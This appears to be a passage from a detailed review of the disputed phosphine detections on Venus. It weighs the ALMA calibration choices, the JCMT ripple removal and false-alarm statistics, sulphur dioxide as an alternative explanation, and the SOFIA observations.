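The April 2021 reply gave two reasons why Villanueva's team had missed the line. One was that the team had kept all the antenna spacings, which raised the noise by a factor of about 2.5. If nothing else changed, that would reduce a 5.4-sigma line to 2.2 sigma, which would be enough to explain the missed detection if all three analyses had kept all the spacings.

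The NRAO analysis left out antenna spacings under 33 metres, according to the caption to Villanueva's comparison of the spectra and an earlier draft of the same paper. The Goddard group also tried leaving them out, which reduced the calibration artefacts but increased the random noise, and no line appeared. Akins and colleagues left out the same spacings, used ALMA's third-order calibration and also found no line.

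How much sensitivity is lost by keeping the short spacings also depends on how the gas is spread. Akins's group simulated several distributions of absorbing gas, many of which lost over 90% of the line even with every spacing included. Gas spread over large areas lost about 95% without the short spacings. A line that keeps 10% of its depth instead of 5% is twice as strong, which offsets most of a 2.5-fold rise in noise.

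### Third order or twelfth

The clearest remaining difference for the whole planet is the order of the calibration polynomial. A third-order curve can change direction at most twice across the band, while a 12th-order curve can do so up to 11 times. If the 12th-order fit covered the full 132 km/s that ALMA recorded, it could turn about once every 12 km/s. That would make it less flexible than the original fit to the spectrum, which allowed the same 11 turns within 80 km/s.

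ALMA staff developed the 12th-order version for this dataset, and in November 2020 Greaves's team expected it to become the archived version, subject to confirmation. The script that Villanueva's and Akins's groups took from the archive used a third-order curve. There is a reasonable case for the higher order, because if the instrument's response has more bends than a third-order curve can follow, the leftover bends stay in the Venus spectrum and can hide a faint line.

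Akins's group attributed the lower noise in Greaves's spectrum to the 12th-order calibration, and thought that calibration might be questionable for the same reason as the original fit. A flexible curve can reduce the measured noise and still leave a narrow trough in the spectrum.

A dip that appears only after flexible calibration could be a real line that ripple had hidden or, equally, a piece of ripple that survived the cleaning. Comparing the two orders at the phosphine frequency alone can't separate these possibilities. Both sides recovered the line of deuterated water, so neither method simply erases real lines, but that doesn't show how often the 12th-order method leaves a false dip of 2 × 10⁻⁵.

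### Choosing part of the planet

Some of the team's other results use only part of the disc and do not need a 12th-order calibration. The choice of region was also the second reason in the April 2021 reply, where the team objected that Villanueva's groups had included areas with bad spectral artefacts. That objection is reasonable, because all three groups averaged over the whole disc and none tested the quieter regions separately. Akins's group did average over equatorial, middle and polar latitudes and reported no sign of the line, though its spectra were noisier than Greaves's.

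In November 2020, Greaves and colleagues reported a 4.4-sigma line in an example circle 4 arcseconds across, after smoothing the Callisto data and subtracting a fourth-order polynomial. They had picked the circle because its spectrum was relatively free of artefacts. The disc's area is about 14 times the circle's. With Gaussian noise, the probability of a 4.4-sigma dip is about 5 × 10⁻⁶ in any one circle and, by the look-elsewhere formula, about 8 × 10⁻⁵ in at least one of 14, equivalent to 3.8 sigma. The noise is a more serious problem than the number of places to look, which is minor by itself. Ripple varies across the disc, and a sigma taken from the cleanest spectrum doesn't account for the spectra that the team passed over.

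The 7.7-sigma result comes from a box about 15.5 by 6 arcseconds, roughly along the equator. Greaves and colleagues chose it to balance coverage of the planet against cancellation of the ripple. Their reason doesn't depend on phosphine. Errors in an array's images tend to be symmetric or antisymmetric about the centre, so they partly cancel in a symmetric region. They also tried bands reaching 20, 30, 40 and 50 degrees from the equator, and the depth of the line changed by only about 10%.

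That is useful evidence that the exact edges of the box don't matter. It is weaker than four separate agreements would be, because the bands are nested and the narrowest covers about half the area of the widest. The team had also fitted a sixth-order polynomial to the images, and noted that this suppressed ripple more at velocities away from zero. The line is judged against the noise level at those velocities, so a milder form of the objection to the original fit applies here.

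The results also differ in a smaller choice, the velocity range over which the team summed the spectrum to calculate the total signal. The range extended 8 km/s either side of the line's centre for the whole planet in November 2020, 7 km/s for the small circle, and 6 km/s for the later box. Each width is sensible, but the published sigma values do not include the uncertainty from choosing it.

### From 20 parts per billion to 1, and up again

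The first ALMA analysis, taken at face value, gave about 7 ppb of phosphine, and recalibration lowered that to about 1 ppb. Astronomy's *Prospects for life on Venus take hit in phosphine reanalysis* reported in November 2020 that the average amount had fallen from 20 ppb to 1 ppb, but the 20 ppb came from the JCMT. Greaves's team had preferred the JCMT for estimating the abundance because a single dish does not lose the large-scale signal that ALMA misses.

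| Date | Data and processing | Phosphine (ppb) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | JCMT, whole planet | 20 |
| September 2020 | ALMA, original calibration | about 7 |
| November 2020 | ALMA, recalibrated, whole planet | about 1, with a range of 1 to 4 |
| November 2020 | ALMA, recalibrated, local peaks | 5 to 10 |
| April 2021 | ALMA, self-calibrated, short spacings removed | about 7 |
| July 2021 | Villanueva's three analyses | under 1 |

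The return to 7 ppb in April 2021 reflects the difficulty of correcting for the missing spacings, not a deeper dip. The team calculated that only 22% of the continuum survived the removal of those spacings. Dividing the line by the surviving continuum therefore gives a ratio about 4.5 times (1/0.22) as large as dividing it by the full brightness of Venus. Using the surviving continuum is correct if the gas is spread across the planet in the same way as the continuum emission, because the array then loses the same share of both. If the gas is patchier, the array keeps a larger share of the line than of the continuum, and the ratio comes out too high. In the later paper, the team divided by the surviving continuum and got 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, about twice the original published ratio, even though the dip had become much fainter.

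Villanueva's limit ranges from 0.7 to 1.5 ppb, depending on how strongly carbon dioxide broadens the phosphine line, which nobody had measured. The limit also applies only to gas above about 75 kilometres. Higher pressure widens the line, and at 70 kilometres it would be 213 km/s wide, wider than the whole recorded band. Any curve that flattens the spectrum would remove a line that wide, so the limit does not cover the clouds, at 50 to 70 kilometres. Greaves's team disagreed about how high the gas must be, but accepted that its processing suppressed the outer parts of the line. In the later paper, the team called the abundance unknown.

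### One morning of data

Every result in this dispute over the corrected data comes from the same three and a half hours of observation on 5 March 2019. Reprocessing can reveal mistakes, as it did with the Callisto model, and show which results depend on a particular setting, but it can't reduce the random noise already in the recording. If that noise happened to produce a small dip at the phosphine frequency that morning, every good analysis will find it.

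The usual rule for averaging shows why counting analyses is misleading. If k measurements each have standard deviation σ, and the correlation between the errors of any two is r, the variance of their average is

σ² × [r + (1 − r)/k].

The variance falls to σ²/k when the observations are independent (r = 0), but it stays near σ² when every group analyzes the same recording, however many groups there are, because r is then close to 1. Villanueva's three negative results are therefore not three independent failures to find phosphine, and the 5.4 and 7.7 sigma results from Greaves's team do not reinforce each other as two independent detections would.

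Competent groups analyzed the same recording and got results ranging from no line to a line at 7.7 sigma. That spread roughly measures the error that comes from analysts' choices, which none of the published sigma values includes. Greaves's team and Akins's group both called for new observations. Greaves's team hoped to use ALMA again after it reopened in 2021, with better-chosen reference objects and additional single-dish measurements to supply the large-scale signal that pairs of antennas miss.

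## The JCMT observations from 2017 to 2026

New observations followed at the JCMT, the single-dish telescope in Hawaii where the search for phosphine began. Greaves's team had observed Venus there on five mornings in June 2017, aiming to set an upper limit on phosphine of a few parts per billion, but found a possible line instead.

### The 2017 spectrum

Greaves and colleagues based the line on 140 spectra, each about two minutes long. The planet's continuum averaged 152 kelvin on the telescope's temperature scale. The line-to-continuum ratio was 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, so the dip was only about 0.04 kelvin deep. The ripple was much larger, and the team removed it in three steps:

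1. They fitted a 4th-order polynomial to a wave up to 2 kelvin high, about 50 times the depth of the line. Its period suggested a reflection between two parts of the receiver half a metre apart.
2. They smoothed the spectrum, fitted a 9th-order polynomial to a fainter wave of up to 0.1 kelvin, and subtracted that curve from the unsmoothed data.
3. They cut the band to 100 km/s, masked the central 10 km/s and fitted an 8th-order polynomial to the ripple that remained.

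This last ripple was the most troublesome, because its troughs were about 9 km/s wide and about as deep as the line. It also drifted, sometimes within half an hour, so the team fitted each two-minute spectrum separately. The result depended heavily on the width of the mask.

| Mask, each side of the line (km/s) | Line-to-continuum ratio (10⁻⁴) | Velocity (km/s) | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
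| 2 | −2.2 | −0.3 ± 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 5 (the team's choice) | −2.5 | −0.2 ± 1.1 | 4.3 |
| 8 | −3.1 | −0.3 ± 0.9 | 6.7 |

A wider mask preserves more of a real line, but also more of any trough in the ripple, so the rise from 3.0 to 6.7 doesn't favour either explanation. The team stopped at 8 km/s because with wider masks the fitted curve bulged upwards in the middle, which can make a line look deeper than it is.

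The team calculated sigma from the scatter among the 140 spectra. Ripple that has the same shape in every spectrum does not add to that scatter, so this sigma does not include that systematic error. The scatter from one channel to the next, which does include leftover ripple, was about 40% higher. Using it instead would lower the signal-to-noise ratio from 4.3 to about 3.1.

A second member of the team processed the data separately, with a single low-order polynomial, and found a similar dip at lower significance. The team also ran 1,000 simulations of a known line with random noise and ripple. With the widest mask, they typically recovered about 60% of the line's true depth. The simulations did not measure how often the method produces a false line.

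### How often does the same recipe find a deeper dip?

In *The statistical reliability of 267 GHz JCMT observations of Venus* (2020), Mark Thompson applied the same procedure to about 4,500 windows across the JCMT band and counted how many gave a dip deeper than the one attributed to phosphine. The share was 65% with simple low-order fits and 25% with the original method. Thompson concluded that the data held no significant evidence for phosphine.

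In their December 2020 reply, Greaves and colleagues argued that Thompson's third- and fourth-order curves were too inflexible for sections 50 km/s wide, where they expected about six peaks and troughs. By their rule, such a section needs a curve of about order 6 if the mask is 10 km/s wide. They also argued that the 8th-order curve, which they had tuned to the region around the phosphine line, was too flexible for flatter parts of the band. These objections could change Thompson's percentages, but probably not by much for the original recipe. When Greaves's team ran its own script on 95 windows, 20% gave a deeper dip.

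The two sides therefore largely agree that a dip of this depth is common. The reply mainly argued, as it also did against Snellen's team, that a false line must have the right velocity as well as enough depth to pass for a real one. Greaves and colleagues later called velocity the more important of the two. To test both together, the team centred 56 of its 95 windows on the frequencies of carbon-bearing molecules unlikely to exist in Venus's clouds, and the other 39 on some of those frequencies shifted by 1 megahertz.

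Three windows had a dip above 3 sigma that matched the expected velocity within its error. The team dismissed two because they coincided with the largest ripples in the band, and the third because its width was uncertain by 50%. Having dismissed all three, the team estimated the false-alarm probability at about 1% or less.

### About 15 independent windows

Thompson included a caveat about the test's statistical power, which was needed because few of the 4,500 windows were independent. The windows were 0.0343 km/s apart, so together they spanned only 154 km/s. A mask is 10 km/s wide and a ripple trough about 9 km/s, so windows closer together than that mostly cover the same piece of ripple. The band therefore contains only about 15 independent windows.

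With 15 independent windows, the standard error of the 25% figure is √(0.25 × 0.75/15), or 11 percentage points. It would be 0.6 points if all 4,500 windows were independent. The 25% figure corresponds to about 4 out of 15 windows, with a 95% interval from 8% to 55%, and the 65% figure corresponds to about 10 out of 15, with an interval from 38% to 88%. Thompson's percentages are therefore very rough, but the conclusion about depth still holds, because even a false-alarm probability of 8% is equivalent to only 1.4 sigma.

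The same shortage of data affects the reply. Greaves and colleagues counted 70 separate regions by dividing 153 km/s of usable band by 2.2 km/s, the range allowed by the error in the line's velocity. This is a reasonable count for the velocity test, because a trough centred on one target can't also be centred on another 3 km/s away. For depth, however, all 70 regions share the same 15 or so pieces of ripple. If a procedure gives no false lines in n independent trials, the highest false-alarm probability still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

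1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This gives 4% for 70 trials and 18% for 15. Even 95 fully independent trials would only rule out values above 3%, so the test was too small to establish a figure of 1%.

The team also reached zero only by dismissing three candidates after seeing them. Counting those gives 3 out of 95, or 3.2%. Some of the reasons for dismissal were sound, but one further check could never have counted against phosphine. It tested whether molecules with two lines in the band showed both, and the two dips on the largest ripples failed because only one line appeared. Phosphine has only one line in the band, so a false phosphine line would pass automatically.

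In later simulations, Greaves found that when a trough in the ripple lies near the target frequency, subtracting a polynomial can deepen the trough and shift it towards the centre of the mask. A false line made this way would tend to appear at about the right velocity, so a close match in velocity is weaker evidence for a real line than it seems. The 95 windows already include this effect because the team ran them through the same script.

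Even the team's own false-alarm estimate implies a much weaker detection than its published signal-to-noise ratio. With Gaussian noise, 4.3 sigma corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 117,000. A false-alarm probability of 1% corresponds to 2.3 sigma, and 3.2% to 1.9 sigma. At 1.9 to 2.3 sigma, the 2017 dip was a good reason to observe Venus again, but it needed strong confirmation, and ALMA's 15-sigma figure did not hold after recalibration.

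### The JCMT-Venus campaigns

In February 2022, a team that included many of the original astronomers began JCMT-Venus, a monitoring programme with phosphine as its main target. *JCMT-Venus* (Tang, Clements and colleagues, 2026) describes three campaigns, in February 2022, July 2023 and August–September 2023. The team made 427 observations across these campaigns, each with two minutes of data. Two more campaigns followed, in April 2025 and July–August 2026.

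Clements, Greaves and Tang say in their 2025 slides, *Phosphine in Venus' Clouds*, that one run gave about 140 times as much information as earlier runs. Little of that gain came from longer observation. The first campaign's 191 observations total about 6.4 hours, compared with about 4.7 hours in 2017. The new receiver is more sensitive, and its much wider band helps mainly with the ripple. The 2017 band held about 16 repeats of the troublesome ripple, while a test spectrum from May 2023 held up to 170 repeats of the fastest one. More repeats make it easier to measure a ripple's period and height.

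Tang and colleagues trace the strongest ripple in the new data, which repeats about every 300 megahertz, to reflections between the receiver's input and a calibration load half a metre away. The 2017 ripple repeated every 16 megahertz, which implies a distance of about 9.4 metres by the c/2D formula. That ripple may have come from reflections between the receiver and the telescope's secondary mirror.

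In July 2023, the observers tried to stop some of the reflections by covering surfaces around the receiver with microwave-absorbing material. According to Greaves, the broad ripple was no weaker afterwards, but it varied less from one spectrum to the next. A stable ripple is easier to subtract. The comparison used only five observations before the change and five after.

### Fourier cleaning

A Fourier transform rewrites a spectrum as a sum of sine waves. A regular ripple appears as one strong wave, while a narrow line spreads across waves of many different periods. Tang and colleagues use this to remove ripple as follows:

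1. Subtract a running average over 64 channels from each observation, which removes the 300-megahertz ripple.
2. Average all the observations from the same day.
3. Replace the four channels at the centre of the line with a straight line between the points on either side.
4. Take the Fourier transform of 401 channels around the line.
5. Keep the waves above a set strength, add them together to make a model of the ripple, and subtract the model from the day's spectrum.

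The method is more automatic than fitting polynomials, but it has the same problem with the mask. Tang and colleagues say their threshold keeps nearly all the waves. The model therefore reproduces almost everything outside the mask, including much of the random noise, and the cleaned spectrum looks very flat there. Inside the mask, the cleaned spectrum is roughly the data minus a straight line. As with the 12th-order ALMA fit, flatness outside the mask is a poor guide to the error inside it.

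The main improvement is that the mask is much narrower. Suppose that a ripple with period P rises and falls by an amount A around its average, and has a trough in the middle of a mask of width w. A straight line drawn across the mask leaves a false dip of depth

A × [1 − cos(πw/P)].

For a ripple with a period of 18 km/s, a 10 km/s mask leaves a false dip of 1.17A, while a four-channel mask, about 2.2 km/s wide, leaves 0.07A. The narrower mask helps less with ripple that has a shorter period. At 9 km/s, about the shortest period in the 2023 data, it leaves 0.28A.

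A narrow mask also removes most of a broad line. Tang and colleagues therefore lose the outer parts of every line, which hold the information about how the gas varies with height. They accept this loss for water and sulphur dioxide because they need only the depth at the line's centre.

### Using Venus's motion

Another method needs no fitted curve. The ripple comes from the telescope and stays at the same frequencies, while a line from Venus shifts as the planet's speed relative to Earth changes. Let R be the ripple, L the line, and v₁ and v₂ the planet's velocities on two dates. If the ripple has not changed, subtracting one spectrum from the other gives

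[R(v) + L(v − v₁)] − [R(v) + L(v − v₂)] = L(v − v₁) − L(v − v₂).

Subtracting spectra taken at different Venus velocities cancels the ripple and leaves the line as a dip next to a peak. The distance between the dip and the peak depends on how much the planet's velocity changed, which astronomers know precisely. This test could not have worked in 2017, because Venus's velocity changed by less than 0.6 km/s over the five mornings and the line was about 3.6 km/s wide.

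In the newer data, Greaves gives a change in the line's velocity of about 3 km/s over three weeks. After subtracting one spectrum from the other, a line 3.6 km/s wide with a typical (Lorentzian) shape would keep about 74% of its depth, while the random noise would rise by a factor of √2. A longer gap between observations separates the dip and peak better but allows more time for the ripple to change. Between May and September 2023, the line moved by 26 km/s, but the ripple did not fully repeat.

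For the subtraction to work, the ripple must stay very stable, even over three weeks. If a wave with an 18 km/s period drifts by half a kilometre per second, the subtraction leaves a wave about 17% as high as the original, and this remaining wave also has dips next to peaks. Tang and colleagues found that the small ripples broadly lined up from one observation to the next, and even between campaigns, but that the remaining differences could "mimic or destroy an absorption feature".

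In the 2025 slides, Clements and colleagues subtract data taken at the start of the July 2023 campaign from data taken at its end and show the results for deuterated water and phosphine. Deuterated water is a useful check because it is known to exist on Venus. A convincing phosphine result would show a dip and a peak the right distance apart and in the right order, with nothing similar elsewhere in the band.

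### Artificial lines for water and sulphur dioxide

Tang and colleagues measured their errors with injection tests. For nearly every observing date, they added 102 artificial lines, one at a time, to parts of the raw spectrum where no real line existed. They put each spectrum through the full procedure and compared the amount of gas recovered with the amount they had added. They used the range from the 16th to the 84th percentile of the errors as that day's error bar. For sulphur dioxide in the first campaign, they could add lines at only 51 positions because the real line was close to the edge of the band.

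Most of the error came from leftover ripple. A peak at the position of the artificial line made the result too low, and a trough made it too high. The size of the error did not depend on the amount of gas added. Testing with artificial lines gives a much better estimate of the error than the flat part of a cleaned spectrum does, because it includes what the procedure does inside the mask.

| Campaign | Observations | Water (ppb) | Sulphur dioxide (ppb) |
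|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 191 | 154 (+15/−17) | 0 ± 2 |
| July 2023 | 122 | 65 (+15/−17) | 23 ± 3 |
| August–September 2023 | 114 | 89 (+14/−15) | 46 ± 3 |

The tests kept the team from mistaking errors for real daily changes in the amount of water. In the first campaign, the measured amount varied from day to day with a standard deviation of 44 ppb. From the artificial lines, the team estimated that errors alone would produce about 41 ppb. Subtracting the variances leaves √(44² − 41²), or about 16 ppb, of possible real variation. Because the 41 ppb estimate was uncertain, the team reported only that the real variation was below 29 ppb.

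The 102 tests are not fully independent, because the artificial lines were one channel apart and about four channels wide, which leaves only about 25 separate positions. That many positions are enough to estimate the usual size of an error, but not the chance of a very rare one. The team gives a significance of 12.9 sigma for the rise in sulphur dioxide from the first campaign to the third. The rise is probably real, but the tests can't confirm a significance that high.

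The tests with artificial lines also depend on the ripple at the real line being similar to the ripple 27 to 55 km/s away, where the team added the artificial lines. Greaves's team made a similar assumption about the original ALMA data, and it turned out to be wrong. This kind of error is less likely with the JCMT data, because the line moves through the ripple as Venus's velocity changes.

These error bars apply only to water and sulphur dioxide. The phosphine signal is much weaker, so an error of the same depth would matter more. A phosphine claim needs its own injection tests and null tests around the phosphine frequency.

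### What the team reports about phosphine

In its 2025 slides, the team concludes that it still finds phosphine, but that the amount may vary over time and across the planet. The team reports a much wider phosphine line in the 2022 data, which would come from gas closer to the clouds, where higher pressure broadens the line. The usual running filter suppresses such a wide line, so the team used a different approach. With it, they recovered deuterated water at the expected depth and width, and they found no false lines when they searched for them. They also acknowledge that their results may be in tension with the upper limits from other observations.

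Those are the right kinds of checks, but the text of the slides doesn't include an abundance or sigma value for the new line, or the number of independent positions covered by the search for false lines. In answer to criticism of the original claim, the slides put the chance of a false detection at the phosphine frequency at under 1.5%. That is about 2.2 sigma, close to the 2020 estimate.

Tang, Clements and colleagues announce "the re-detection of PH3" in *JCMT-Venus* (2026), an abstract for a September 2026 conference, and say they will discuss its robustness. The abstract's figures and detailed findings are about water and sulphur dioxide, and it gives no depth, abundance or significance for phosphine. The November paper of the same name is also about those two gases. It cites a 2026 paper by Clements, Greaves, Tang and others in *Publications of the Astronomical Society of the Pacific*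 for the details of the observations and the early processing.

If phosphine varies, that could explain why only some observations find it. The idea is reasonable, because sulphur dioxide varied a great deal between campaigns. But it also makes the detection claim harder to disprove, since any failure to find the line could be explained by the gas being absent that day. The slides suggest a difference between the planet's day and night sides, which is easier to test. The 2026 campaign observed mostly the day side, so the team could state in advance how strong the line should be there and then check.

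### The same telescope and many of the same people

Space Daily's *Scientists reported phosphine in Venus's clouds in 2020* (2026) lists overlapping teams among the reasons the finding remains contested. Nine of the 2020 discovery paper's 19 authors, including Greaves and Clements, are among the 31 JCMT-Venus team members named in the slides. Three of the September abstract's five authors also signed the discovery paper. The Royal Astronomical Society's *Life on Venus?* names Greaves, Clements and Tang as the scientific contacts for VERVE, a proposed small probe that would travel to Venus with a European spacecraft.

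The new detection is less independent than one by a different group would be, because the same people may make similar choices about masks and filters. Much of the ripple also comes from the telescope itself, which a new receiver doesn't change. The lack of full independence is not evidence that the result is wrong, and few people know the telescope's ripple better than this group.

The new observations are still more informative than another analysis of the 2017 data, because their random noise is new and the line falls in a different part of the ripple. Venus was moving away from Earth at about 13.8 km/s during the 2017 observations and approaching at about 13.7 km/s in the May 2023 test data. A trough at a fixed frequency that looked like phosphine in 2017 would have been more than 27 km/s from the line's expected position in 2023.

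Other groups can check the work because the observations are in the JCMT's public archive and Tang provides the code for the water and sulphur dioxide analysis on request. In 2020, Thompson published a reanalysis about six weeks after the discovery paper, using the scripts that Greaves's team had released.

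## Phosphine or sulphur dioxide

Even if the dip is real, phosphine may not be its cause. Sulphur dioxide (SO₂), a gas long known to exist on Venus, has a weak line almost on top of the phosphine line. Phosphine absorbs at 266.944513 gigahertz and sulphur dioxide at 266.943329, a difference of 1.184 megahertz. As a velocity, that is

c × 1.184/266,944.5 = 1.3 km/s.

The sulphur dioxide line lies at +1.3 km/s on a plot with phosphine at zero. The claimed dips are about 4 km/s wide, so a spectrum cannot show the two lines separately. Astronomers can still measure the centre of a dip to within a fraction of its width and see which gas's line is closer to it.

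| Dip | Centre (km/s) | Distance from phosphine | Distance from sulphur dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| JCMT, 2017 | −0.2 ± 1.1 | 0.2 sigma | 1.4 sigma |
| ALMA, original calibration | +0.7 ± 0.3 | 2.3 sigma | 2.1 sigma |
| ALMA, later 7.7-sigma result | −0.2 ± 0.5 | 0.4 sigma | 3.1 sigma |

The JCMT measurement is too uncertain to decide between the gases, and the original ALMA dip was centred about halfway between their lines. Only the last result clearly favours phosphine, and it doesn't exclude a mixture. If sulphur dioxide supplies a fraction f of the dip, the centre moves to about 1.3f km/s, and the measured centre allows f up to 0.47 at 95% confidence. Leftover ripple could also have shifted the dip, because subtracting a polynomial can pull a trough towards the phosphine frequency.

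### The case for sulphur dioxide

Villanueva and colleagues calculated how deep the sulphur dioxide line should be, using the temperatures and gas amounts in the original phosphine paper, which assumed about 100 ppb of sulphur dioxide between 70 and 90 kilometres. When they subtracted the predicted line from the JCMT spectrum, the rest of the dip was no larger than the noise. They also found that a profile based on Venus Express orbiter measurements, rising from about 30 ppb at 80 kilometres to 300 ppb at 95, reproduced the whole dip. In *Claimed detection of PH3 in the clouds of Venus is consistent with mesospheric SO2*, Lincowski, Meadows and colleagues (2021) proposed a similar profile for the mesosphere, the layer from roughly the cloud tops to 110 kilometres.

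Researchers disagree about whether Venus had that much sulphur dioxide in June 2017. Greaves and colleagues objected in November 2020 that the amount required, about 150 ppb, would be an extreme outlier, since 21 JCMT observations between 2004 and 2008 ranged from 0 to 76 ppb. Villanueva's team cited other measurements at an altitude of 80 kilometres, many from spacecraft, that often exceeded 100 ppb and occasionally 1,000 ppb. Akins and colleagues added that infrared observations had shown hundreds of ppb at the cloud tops within a month of the ALMA observations.

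Recent data weaken that last point. In 2023 the cloud tops held about 450 ppb of sulphur dioxide, but Tang and colleagues measured averages of only 23 and 46 ppb at 80 to 110 kilometres. A large amount at the cloud tops therefore doesn't imply a large amount higher up, where a narrow line would form.

### Why a narrow line means high gas

Gas at higher pressure produces a wider spectral line. Subtracting a baseline from the spectrum removes very wide lines, so Villanueva's ALMA limit did not cover the clouds. The width is the pressure multiplied by a broadening coefficient, usually estimated at 0.186 cm⁻¹ per atmosphere for phosphine in carbon dioxide. At that value, the line narrows from 213 km/s at an altitude of 70 kilometres to about 20 km/s at 81 kilometres.

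Villanueva's team tested this by simulating a layer of phosphine 10 kilometres thick at different heights and subtracting a sixth-order polynomial from each spectrum. A dip remained only when the phosphine was above 75 kilometres. The chemical model in the original paper put phosphine only below 70 kilometres and predicted a flat spectrum. If the observed line is phosphine, the gas producing it is not in the clouds.

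Phosphine is hard to explain at those heights because sunlight should destroy it quickly. *Venusian phosphine* (Bains, Petkowski and colleagues, 2021) puts its half-life above the clouds at seconds. Sulphur dioxide is easier to explain, since astronomers regularly detect it there.

Greaves and colleagues suggested two possible solutions in April 2021. Upward mixing might be fast enough to replace the phosphine that sunlight destroys, or the broadening coefficient might be small, so that gas lower down could produce a narrow line. But for gas at 70 kilometres to produce a line 20 km/s wide, the coefficient would have to be about 0.017, a seventh of the lowest estimate in Villanueva's paper. In a later paper, they agreed that phosphine confined to the mesosphere is problematic.

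### The missing companion line

Sulphur dioxide has another line at 267.537 gigahertz, about 40 times as deep as the one beside phosphine. If sulphur dioxide caused the whole ALMA dip, which had a line-to-continuum ratio of 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, this second line would remove about 0.7% of the continuum. ALMA recorded both frequencies at the same time. Greaves's team did not find the second line and set an upper limit of 3 ppb on sulphur dioxide, which would account for less than 2% of the dip. By the same scaling, the whole dip would require about 150 ppb.

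Akins's group questioned such limits because ALMA loses much of the signal from widespread gas. The group's simulations suggested that ALMA could miss hundreds of ppb of sulphur dioxide. The ALMA data showed only about a tenth as much water as earlier ALMA observations, which is some evidence for a loss of this size.

The objection is correct about the amount of sulphur dioxide, but the gas still doesn't explain the dip. Both sulphur dioxide lines come from the same gas, so ALMA weakens them equally. If Venus had 200 ppb of sulphur dioxide and ALMA lost 95% of the signal, both the companion line and the line beside phosphine would look like 10 ppb. The line beside phosphine would then supply only about 7% of the observed dip.

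Greaves's team could think of only one exception. The sulphur dioxide line beside phosphine comes from molecules with more energy, so warm gas strengthens it relative to the companion line. If the warm gas were also patchier than the cold gas above it, ALMA would keep more of that line's signal. Observations suggest the opposite, because winds quickly spread out plumes of sulphur dioxide lower in the atmosphere.

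The team's method for reducing the ripple around the companion line was weaker. They subtracted another stretch of the same spectrum, about 145 km/s away, chosen because its ripple looked similar. A stretch chosen this way might also cancel part of a real line. But even if the subtraction removed nine-tenths of the companion line, the true limit would be 30 ppb and sulphur dioxide would supply only a fifth of the dip.

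The 2017 JCMT dip needed a separate check for sulphur dioxide. Its band contained no strong sulphur dioxide line, and Akins's group rightly objected to applying a limit from ALMA data taken 21 months later. Greaves and colleagues then found archived JCMT spectra that covered another sulphur dioxide line, at 346.652 gigahertz. The last spectrum was taken on 6 June 2017, three days before the phosphine observations began. It matched 20 to 25 ppb of sulphur dioxide, which would produce 9 to 11% of the dip. The sulphur dioxide profile proposed by Lincowski's group would have made the 346.652 gigahertz line about ten times deeper than observed.

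For sulphur dioxide to explain the dip, it would have had to increase about tenfold across the planet within days. The most extreme change that Greaves's team cites is a 2.5-fold fall over five days, seen only near the equator. Tang's daily monitoring also makes such a jump unlikely, because even in the most variable of the three campaigns, the real day-to-day variation had a standard deviation of 4 to 11 ppb.

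Sulphur dioxide is therefore a poor explanation for most of either dip, but that doesn't show that the dips are real. Subtracting its contribution lowered the JCMT signal from 6.7 to about 6 sigma, and neither figure accounts for the chance that ripple produced the dip.

The February 2022 JCMT campaign allows a cleaner test, because the receiver covered the phosphine frequency and the strong sulphur dioxide line at the same time. Tang's sulphur dioxide figure is 0 ± 2 ppb, and even 2 ppb would produce only about 1% of a dip as deep as the one in 2017, so a narrow dip in those data would not be sulphur dioxide. But the phosphine line that the JCMT-Venus team reports from that campaign is much wider, so it would come from gas lower in the atmosphere. Tang's figure applies above about 80 kilometres, and infrared observations found about 100 ppb at the cloud tops at around that time. To rule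 out sulphur dioxide as the source of the wide line, the team would need to look for an equally wide sulphur dioxide line.

### Phosphine's other lines

The usual way to check a claim based on one line is to look for another line of the same molecule. A rival gas that absorbs near one phosphine line is unlikely to absorb near the next. Ripple is also less likely to mimic both lines. If ripple produces a convincing false dip at one chosen frequency 3% of the time, and the ripples at two frequencies are independent, it will do so at both about 0.1% of the time. Encrenaz and colleagues (2020) wrote in *A stringent upper limit of the PH3 abundance at the cloud top of Venus* that a second phosphine line was "definitely needed" to confirm the detection.

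The team looked for a phosphine line in infrared spectra taken in March 2015 with NASA's Infrared Telescope Facility in Hawaii. Only one line was usable, because the others overlapped a strong carbon dioxide line or fell where two sections of the spectrum joined. The noise was about a thousandth of the continuum, and no phosphine appeared. The team compared the spectrum with a nearby carbon dioxide line to set a 3-sigma upper limit of 5 ppb on phosphine.

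The infrared limit rules out the 20 ppb of phosphine, spread evenly through the mesosphere, that the original paper's simplest model assumed. The infrared light came from the cloud tops and the few kilometres above them, so the limit doesn't rule out phosphine deeper in the clouds or in a separate layer above 75 kilometres.

| Observation | Approximate height (km) | Phosphine (ppb) |
|---|---|---|
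| Infrared Telescope Facility, 2015 | 60, and a few km above | under 5 |
| Venus Express, infrared | 60–95 | under 20; strictest limit 0.2, at 69 km |
| SOFIA, 2021, Cordiner and colleagues | 75–110 | under 0.8 |
| SOFIA, 2021, Greaves's team | 80 | about 3 |
| Pioneer Venus probe, 1978 | 51 | hundreds or more |

### One SOFIA dataset, two answers

SOFIA was a telescope on an aircraft that flew high enough to observe frequencies that Earth's atmosphere blocks from the ground. Cordiner, Villanueva and colleagues used it to observe Venus for 36 minutes over three flights in November 2021 (*Phosphine in the Venusian Atmosphere*, 2022). They targeted two phosphine lines near 534 gigahertz and four near 1,067 gigahertz.

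The spectra had ripples of about 0.7% of the continuum. The team masked the phosphine lines, fitted the strongest sine wave in the rest of the spectrum, subtracted it and repeated this seven times. When they subtracted the same waves from a simulated spectrum, its narrow phosphine lines survived almost unchanged. The four higher-frequency lines gave an upper limit on phosphine of 0.8 ppb at 99% confidence. The best fit to the lower-frequency pair was 2.3 ppb, but at only 1.5 sigma, with an upper limit of about 7 ppb.

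In 2023 Greaves's team reported a 5.7-sigma candidate detection in the same data. They argued that much of the ripple came from spectra of the hot and cold objects used for calibration. Measuring a line-to-continuum ratio doesn't require those spectra, so they compared Venus directly with the adjacent sky. They removed the remaining ripple with a Fourier transform and averaged 24 pieces of spectrum, covering four lines in each of six observations. The averaged spectrum fitted 3 ppb of phosphine.

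Three of the four lines were visible after the six observations were averaged. The missing line is a minor problem, because 5.7 sigma shared equally among four lines gives each only about 2.9. As a null test, the team repeated the procedure at 50 sets of frequencies with no phosphine lines, and none produced a similar dip. Even if all 50 trials were independent, finding no false lines would be compatible with a false-alarm probability of up to 5.8%, or about 1.6 sigma. The test supports the candidate, but 50 trials are far too few to confirm 5.7 sigma.

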